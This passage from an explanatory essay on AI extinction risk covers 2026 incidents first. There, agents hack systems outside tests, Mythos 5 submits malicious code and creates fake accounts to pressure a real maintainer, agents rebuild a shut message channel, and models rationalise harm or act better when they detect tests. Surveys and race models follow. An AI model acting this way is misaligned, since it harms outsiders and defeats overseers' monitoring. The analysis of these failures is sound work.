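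Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight. A search of about 481 million records of what its models had done and written found no other case as serious.

### The British replay experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident in July 2026 while testing Mythos 5. This time the internet access was deliberate, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept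 it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Mythos 5 attacked a stranger only because it mistook the stranger for part of a game. If it would have attacked anyway, the problem is worse than a lack of information. The researchers simulated the moment before the model submitted the code and edited its notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it was left to continue its task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack,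 it still did so in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would answer that attacking would hurt real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

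Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers found many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated and no bad arguments that the maintainer was real. This looks more like making excuses than honest confusion.

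Newer models do better in tests of this kind. In Anthropic's simulation of its own worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. But the later models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the British experiments, perhaps in part because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for the results to be informative. As models get better at spotting tests, a good result becomes harder to interpret, because it may come from a safer model or from one that behaves better when it detects a test.

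### Which premises the incidents support

The incidents leave little doubt that companies will build capable systems that pursue goals. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked for days, changed their plans when blocked, and divided the work among themselves, with one agent directing hundreds of others.

They are also good evidence that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. OpenAI, Anthropic and their outside testers all wanted models that would stay within an exercise, but the models often did not. The British result adds that a model can identify the right action and still not take it, so developers learn less than they might hope by asking a model what it would do. Yet these systems were trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and went too far in doing so. This fits Amodei's moderate version of the argument better than MIRI's picture of a mind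 with goals unrelated to ours. It is only partly reassuring, since a much more capable system that would do anything to finish its task could also be very dangerous.

The evidence that such systems seek power is more mixed. The agents collected credentials, computing power and access to networks because these were useful for passing a test, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. None of this shows a drive for self-preservation. METR found that some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the group, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems only after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

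People at OpenAI were slow to understand what they were seeing, which bears on whether humans would stop a dangerous system in time. In late May, a team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and saw no need to stop the run. In early July, the company shut down the channel through which agents were exchanging messages, but the agents built another within days. OpenAI detected the later activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. In August, Anthropic discovered a break-in that had happened in January. One type of monitor that it tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

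These failures look fixable. OpenAI calculated that its existing monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if they had been running. It also found that the instructions and controls around its public products could make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. Both companies have since tightened their monitoring, and OpenAI paused some training. Carlsmith expected people to respond to early failures roughly this way. The incidents are therefore better evidence that people will overlook warnings than that they will be unable to act on warnings they understand.

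The incidents provide almost no evidence about whether loss of control would lead to extinction. None of these systems could have killed everyone. They ran on computers that people owned, powered and could disconnect, and they could not have kept running without human labour. Someone who doubts that a misaligned system could defeat humanity, or would try to kill people, can accept every finding above.

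It is also hard to estimate from these incidents how often a model would do this in ordinary use, where Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely. Anthropic's seven bad runs were among 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. The British tests produced nine bad runs out of 43, but they gave a capable model a difficult hacking task and an open internet connection.

The incidents should raise someone's estimate of extinction risk only to the extent that they are more likely if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it is not. Suppose they are twice as likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, an estimate of 1% should rise to about 2%, 5% to 9.5%, and 50% to 67%. The factor of two is an illustration, and someone who thinks all new software misbehaves in testing would choose a number closer to one. With a factor of two or less, people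 who started far apart will still be far apart after seeing the same evidence.

### What experts say when asked for a number

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the largest survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues ran it in late 2023 and published it in 2025. They wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. Each respondent received one of the first three questions below at random, and nearly all answered the fourth.

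| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of machines that outperform humans at every task is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 9% |

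Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The survey is strong evidence that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers. But the first three questions include futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone.

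*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They estimated that 18 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The estimate was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and was 16.6% for competition between developers. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical precautions.

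These numbers sound more alarming than Grace's, but they refer to a far smaller disaster. Saeri and colleagues called an outcome catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage to the United States in 2005. An expert could therefore give all 24 risks a high score and still think extinction almost impossible. The researchers describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as observed frequencies.

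Individual estimates range even more widely. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%. TIME reported in October 2026 that Geoffrey Irving, who has served as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts it at 50%. Hubinger puts it above 10% within ten years, and the leaders of MIRI put it above 90% unless governments intervene.

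### Why the numbers differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different periods. Hubinger's 10% was for the next decade, while the median researcher's 5%, in answer to one of Grace's questions, was for a century. If the danger were the same every year, 10% in a decade would mean about a 54% chance by 2100, and 5% in a century would mean about 0.5% per decade. Hubinger's estimate would then be about twenty times the median researcher's, rather than twice. But the danger probably isn't constant, because most people who fear superintelligence think the risk will be greatest in the years around its arrival.

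The wording of a question also affects the answers when it should not. A failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet researchers asked about that one way gave a median probability twice as high as the median for all of them, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine. The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and when they would be able to do every job. The forecasts for an even chance were 2047 and 2116, although the two events should come fairly close together.

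Choosing whom to ask is another problem. Researchers who publish on AI know how it works, but most have no record of predicting its effects on society. People who study AI safety have thought longest about extinction, but many of them chose the work because they were already worried. Employees of AI companies may see more, but their careers and shares could bias them towards optimism, or towards stories that make their products sound powerful.

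In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists debate the risk with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. After months of argument, neither side had persuaded the other: the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would advance. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to distrust any estimate, high or low, that relied on slow progress. But participants who did better on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest, so their record does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

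The deepest problem in estimating the risk is the lack of a base rate, a known frequency of similar events. A forecaster who wants to know whether a government will fall can count how often such governments have fallen, but there are no past cases of a species building superintelligence. The record of new technologies that people feared would end the world, none of which has done so, suggests that the risk is tiny. The extinction of other human species and many large animals after *Homo sapiens* spread suggests that it is high. Both comparisons are reasonable, but each leaves out an important difference. Earlier technologies did not pursue goals, and other species had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people have some say in how AI turns out.

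### Acting on a probability that might be 1% or 50%

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an estimate deserves trust if it comes from the record of past cases or from a well-tested theory. They say estimates of extinction from AI have neither basis and are feelings stated with the precision of measurements. Nobody can check the estimates afterwards either, because humanity's survival would be compatible with both a 1% forecast and a 50% one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

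The argument for using the numbers is that governments and companies have to decide something. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is acting as though the probability were zero, which is harder to defend than 1% or 5%. Even at 1%, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, 1% of the eight billion people now alive. Regulators act on far smaller probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core is one chance in 10,000 per year, and such an accident would threaten a region at most. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, which they can't do for AI. But it does show that a risk can deserve expensive precautions even if its probability is far below 50%.

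A decision-maker often doesn't need to know the exact probability of extinction, only whether it is high enough to make a measure worthwhile. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, but 20 million people would die because new medicines arrived later. If the risk is 50%, the delay lowers it by five percentage points, which saves 400 million lives on average. If the risk is 1%, the delay lowers it by a tenth of a point, which saves eight million. The delay is worthwhile at any risk above 2.5%. These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations, who would raise the stakes. But with a threshold like this, people don't have to settle whether the risk is 10% or 50%, only whether it is above 2.5%, and they agree more about that. Other measures have much lower thresholds. Monitoring every agent in a hacking test takes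 money and slows the work somewhat, but the events of July 2026 would justify it even if the risk of extinction were zero.

Uncertainty about the probability also doesn't justify using the lowest figure. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50% should act as if it were 25.5%, the average of the two. High estimates therefore have a large effect even on people who only half believe them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this makes policy too easy to influence, since anyone can announce a frightening number. The remedy is to give less weight to poorly argued estimates, which requires examining their premises. Someone who gave the 50% estimate only a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise believed 1%, should act as if the risk were 5.9%.

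The estimates are too unreliable to justify a policy that makes sense at 12% but not at 8%, but they are good enough to reject the view that the risk is too small to consider. A large share of the people who know the technology best put it at 10% or more, and the incidents of 2026 have made the early steps of the argument more credible. A decision-maker would need a positive reason to be confident that these people are wrong before dismissing the risk. The lack of a base rate is not such a reason, because it undermines confidence in a low estimate as much as in a high one.

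A company deciding whether to race needs to know how much the risk would rise or fall if it slowed down while its rivals did not. Neither survey covered this, and even an accurate figure for the total risk would not answer it. Two people who both put the risk at 50% could still disagree about the effect of slowing down, because one might think that every additional developer makes the race more dangerous and the other that the most careful developer is the best hope of avoiding disaster.

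## Why competitors race: the prisoner's dilemma and the cost of safety

A developer that slows down loses little unless it matters who arrives first, and for most inventions that has hardly mattered except to the inventors. Scott Alexander gives examples in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, and Karl Benz and Henry Ford from cars, but their countries gained no lasting power over others as a result, and every developed country now has both technologies.

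Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber than the nuclear bomb. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its rivals simply had somewhat worse planes, and an AI developer two years behind similarly has a weaker model. With nuclear weapons, a country either had the bomb or didn't, because no country could build a slightly worse one that destroyed half a city. The exception for AI would be a threshold beyond which it improves itself so fast that nobody else can catch up.

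Alexander criticizes people who call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises alignment, but a race that must be won when someone proposes delay. He is right that these views fit badly together, but there is a position between them. A temporary lead can matter a great deal, as it did with the atomic bomb in 1945, and a country with much better AI for hacking might do lasting harm in a year. Companies also race for smaller prizes than world power, such as becoming the next Ford.

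A large prize for being first makes a race dangerous only if developers can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists both conditions. Safety work slows AI developers because tests delay releases and chips running safety experiments cannot be used to train a stronger model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Those pressures work best on faults that customers notice, and much less well on faults that appear only when a system is powerful enough to take over.

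### The prisoner's dilemma

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the same structure to two countries. In their model, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI carefully or to hurry, and one of them is certain to develop it first.

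Suppose that getting AGI first is worth 10 to a country and getting it second is worth 2. If both countries move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that hurries while the other is careful has a 75% chance. If either hurries, both lose 1 for the added danger of a catastrophe that would hit them both. With these invented numbers, the RAND researchers' rules produce the following average results.

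| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6 for each | 3 for Country 1, 7 for Country 2 |
| **Country 1 hurries** | 7 for Country 1, 3 for Country 2 | 5 for each |

If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 gets 6 by being careful too. By hurrying it gets 75% of 10 plus 25% of 2, minus 1, which is 7. If Country 2 hurries, Country 1 gets only 3 by being careful and 5 by hurrying. So Country 1 should hurry whatever Country 2 does, and Country 2 should hurry for the same reasons. Both end up with 5 when they could have had 6, because hurrying adds danger and still leaves each with a 50% chance of being first.

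It would not help for the two countries to promise each other to be careful. Even if Country 2 believed Country 1's promise, it would get 7 by hurrying and only 6 by keeping its own.

The result depends on the size of the danger. Hurrying alone raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the country gains 2 and loses 1 to the danger. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − q)(A − B) > c, where A is the value of being first, B the value of being second, c the loss both countries share from the danger, and q the chance that a careful country beats one that hurries. If c were 3 instead of 1, a country that broke an agreement to be careful would get 5 instead of 6. The game would then be a trust dilemma, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues is the better description of AI.

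However, a larger danger does not deter a country that is sure its rival will hurry. Such a country suffers the shared cost whether or not it hurries, so hurrying leaves it 2 better off even if c is 1,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding that players race however large the catastrophe is, because it strikes winner and loser alike.

That reasoning is sound only if a second racer adds little to the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume it adds none, and they acknowledge that this assumption could change their results. With the numbers above, if the shared loss when both countries hurried were more than 3 instead of 1, each would do better to stay careful even when the other hurried. The assumption seems doubtful for AI, because two rushed projects create two chances for a dangerous system to escape. It would be reasonable if the first project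 were almost certain to cause a disaster by itself.

The RAND researchers also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but real governments may not. A government that thinks the danger is negligible will hurry even if its rival is terrified, and the rival may then hurry too.

### Choosing more than once

In practice, countries can change course every year until someone builds AGI, and they can punish each other for hurrying. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider a repeated game in which AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, each country earns something from ordinary progress in AI.

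This example keeps the numbers in the table and adds yearly payoffs. Each country earns 1 in a year when both are careful and 0.5 when both hurry, while a country that hurries alone earns 1.5. Each threatens to hurry forever if the other hurries once. By the researchers' formula, this threat keeps both careful as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is below 50%. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive so soon that the head start outweighs the lost benefits of future cooperation.

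So restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is when most people who fear AGI would want restraint more than ever. The threat also fails if a country can hurry in secret. And if both countries knew which round would be the last, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

### How much safety a racing team gives up

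Competitors in the RAND game can choose between only two speeds. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled competitors who could choose any level of safety, and asked how much safety they would sacrifice. Most later models of AI races build on this model or respond to it.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is x − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

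Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with no enmity doesn't care who succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters. A team can add at most 1 to its score by abandoning safety, which is a big advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 but a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

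Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth se to the team, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en).

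If each team knows only its own capability, a similar calculation gives s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose capability is Δ higher, the runner-up must set its safety Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then succeed with probability s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e.

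| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise that plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety of 2/2 = 1 and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of half that number. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to five in twelve, or about 42%.

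The formulas give these chances of disaster for that case and four variations on it:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | No knowledge | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer because there is less to gain by beating a rival. Greater differences in skill also make it safer, because cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals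 than one.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams do not know where they stand. A team that does not know may already be ahead, in which case it would gain nothing by giving up safety. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, since it will probably be beaten otherwise.

Teams can also take more risk when they know their rivals' capabilities. Suppose that, in the worked case above, one team's capability is 2 and the other's is 1.9. The leader chooses complete safety if it knows only its own capability, but cuts its safety to 0.1 if it can see how close its rival is, which makes the chance of disaster 90%. Seeing that a rival is far behind can have the opposite effect. A team with a capability of 1.2 would choose a safety of 0.6 if it knew nothing about its rival, but complete safety if it could see that the rival's capability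 was only 0.1. In the table's last row, where enmity and μ are both low, this second effect is larger, so full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead allows luck to affect who wins. The paper calls a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improves a competitor's chances more when less depends on luck.

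Luck also affects whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, it does so only if a lead of 0.1 gives at least about a 65% chance of winning. If that chance is lower, openness is safer than secrecy. Whether AI companies should reveal their progress to one another therefore depends partly on how reliably extra effort produces a better model. If more computing power gives predictable improvements, the company in the lead is more likely to win, and openness may do harm.

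The history that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe shows how much a mistaken belief about a rival can matter. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the launch of the satellite Sputnik, which everyone could see and which started a close, open race into space. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because they were chosen to fit and there is only one for each combination of secrecy and distance.

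The researchers also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance during tests. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less. AI development is plausibly such a race. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before OpenAI had won the race.

### How bad a rival's victory has to be

Armstrong and colleagues' most important assumption is that, at full enmity, a team considers disaster no worse than a rival's victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume the same. This may be reasonable for a disaster that ruins a project or a war that kills many soldiers, but it is a strange way to value the death of everyone, including the team's own members and their families.

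At lower enmity, a team can regard disaster as worse than defeat, and the formulas give much lower risks. Suppose a team values its own success at 10, a rival's success at −10 and extinction at −1,000. Its enmity, on the scale from 0 to 1, is 20 divided by 1,010, or about 0.02. With two teams and a μ of 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.02 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 1% if the teams know everything about each other, and from 33% to 9% if each knows only its own capability. The model therefore shows that people might accept a high risk of disaster to win if they hated losing almost as much as dying, or did not believe that the disaster would be extinction, but not that people who regard extinction as far worse than defeat would do so.

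Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out the fear that AI companies talk about most, which is that a careless competitor will cause a disaster. A company can have this fear without enmity, meaning dislike of a rival's success. Every team in the model has the same attitude to disaster, so none is careless by nature. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to capturing this fear by letting some states mind a disaster less than others. They find that a state facing such a rival takes fewer precautions than it would against a state as cautious as itself.

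These models also assume that people calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between a safe move that advanced them one step and an unsafe move that advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the risk that a player would suffer a setback if they won or drew, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

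Participants were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. Their opponent's last move predicted their choices, but their general appetite for risk did not. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose one next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need repeating. The experiment is fair evidence that a rival's recklessness makes people more reckless. But a player's unsafe moves endangered only that player, so the experiment can't show whether people would behave the same way if they might kill everyone.

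### Races between companies and races between states

The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Abraham and colleagues treat them as a single race by assuming that countries guide what their companies do. Companies and countries face similar incentives, but they compete for different prizes and have different ways to get out of the race.

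AI companies compete for customers and investment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three of them during the period in which AI goes from automating the work of AI engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the pace that maximised their combined value, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. The companies would choose this shared pace for the sake of their own future profits, even if they cared about nobody else.

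The companies don't choose it separately, because a company that slows down alone removes only its own share of the danger and gives its competitors a better chance of the prize. In the model, if speed did not affect who won the prize, the three companies would take 55 months even without a common rule, and the risk would be 12%. The risk rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

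These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that competition explains how fast real companies go. It is more useful for comparing remedies. One such remedy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, requiring each company to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only to 54%, partly because the companies respond by speeding up.

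*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, companies race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. In other models, companies have a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may delay to learn from its rivals' experiments, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two profit-seeking companies may restrain themselves if the danger is high enough.

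A government can change the incentives for companies within its borders by holding them all to the same pace, fining those that exceed it, and making companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that races only because its competitors do should welcome a well-designed rule of this kind, because obeying it would not put the company behind them. If it opposes every such rule, it probably has another reason for going fast, such as profit or fear of foreign competitors.

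No government stands above the United States and China, so they would have to agree on limits themselves, and each would have to detect and punish the other's violations. States may also have more to lose than companies. A company beaten to AGI might go bankrupt, but a state might fear for its independence, which in Armstrong and colleagues' terms means higher enmity. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Unlike a race between companies, a race between governments could also make a war between great powers more likely.

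Measures that slow the race between companies can speed up the race between countries. In Gan's model, companies that published every advance at once would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because none could get ahead. But foreign developers could read the same publications, and a government that feared those developers might press its own companies to go faster.

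## When stopping serves a competitor's own interest

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would call for a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers to mean that each company wants to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

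A company in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome its rivals' pause and keep building. Hassabis described a different preference, which makes sense if the danger is great enough. But he gave up nothing by saying so, so his answer is weak evidence of what Google would do.

### How a larger danger changes the game

In the two-country prisoner's dilemma, a country that hurried alone gained 2 from its better chance of winning, but both countries lost 1 from the added danger if either hurried. Suppose instead that both lose c if only one hurries and d if both do. A country then gains by hurrying against a careful rival only if c is less than 2, and against a hurrying rival only if d − c, the loss added by the second country's hurrying, is less than 2. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four different games.

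| Game | c | d | Each, if both are careful | The one that hurries alone | The one that is careful alone | Each, if both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| No dilemma | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A country in this game doesn't want to cheat a careful rival and hurries only if it expects that rival to hurry.

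The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Two countries developing AI are in a similar position if the second racer adds a lot to the danger. Each wants to race while the other holds back, but each would rather hold back than have both race.

The right approach depends on which game the countries are in, because what helps in one can do harm in another. Reassurance works in a trust dilemma but is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country needs to fear a penalty for racing. In chicken, a country can gain by convincing its rival that it will never slow down, because the rival then does better to give way. If both try this, they may both end up racing. Different parts of the AI contest may be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability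 as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

A country in a trust dilemma can have good reason to be careful without being certain that its rival will be. If the second racer adds nothing to the danger, being careful is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will be careful is above 2/c, where c is the shared loss. This threshold falls as the loss grows, from 67% when c is 3 to 20% when c is 10 and 2% when c is 100.

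### Why a race would endanger the winner

People who want the United States to race usually argue that superintelligence would put every country without it at the mercy of the one that had it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that the United States should not race.

The argument that stopping serves a competitor's own interest begins with two assumptions that the case for racing also needs. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the winner would not have a decisive advantage over a country that could still destroy its cities. The second assumption is that states are rational and well informed and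 put their own survival first. A state that didn't understand what superintelligence could do would have no reason to race for it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the United States raced in such a world, China would see the project as a threat to its survival and would have a reason to stop it before it was finished. China could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Advocates of racing have given China grounds for fear. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

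The United States could escape this danger in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman think that each is unlikely or defeats the purpose of racing. If China did not understand the importance of superintelligence, there would be no rival to beat. Hiding the project would be very difficult, because it would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers. If China held back because it expected to win the race, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. And if China can steal the results by spying, the American lead will not last, while if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

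Even if the project survives all this, its makers may lose control of what they build. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that the first assumption makes it both more likely and more harmful. A system that can defeat every foreign army can probably defeat its own country's army too. If its abilities increase suddenly, engineers will have little time to check whether the methods that controlled weaker systems still work.

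Even if an AI system obeys its makers, a race to protect American democracy from China could end that democracy. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own legislature, courts and army as over foreign countries, so they could much more easily stage a coup against the government that funded it. A hurried, secret project would give the public little chance to prevent a coup.

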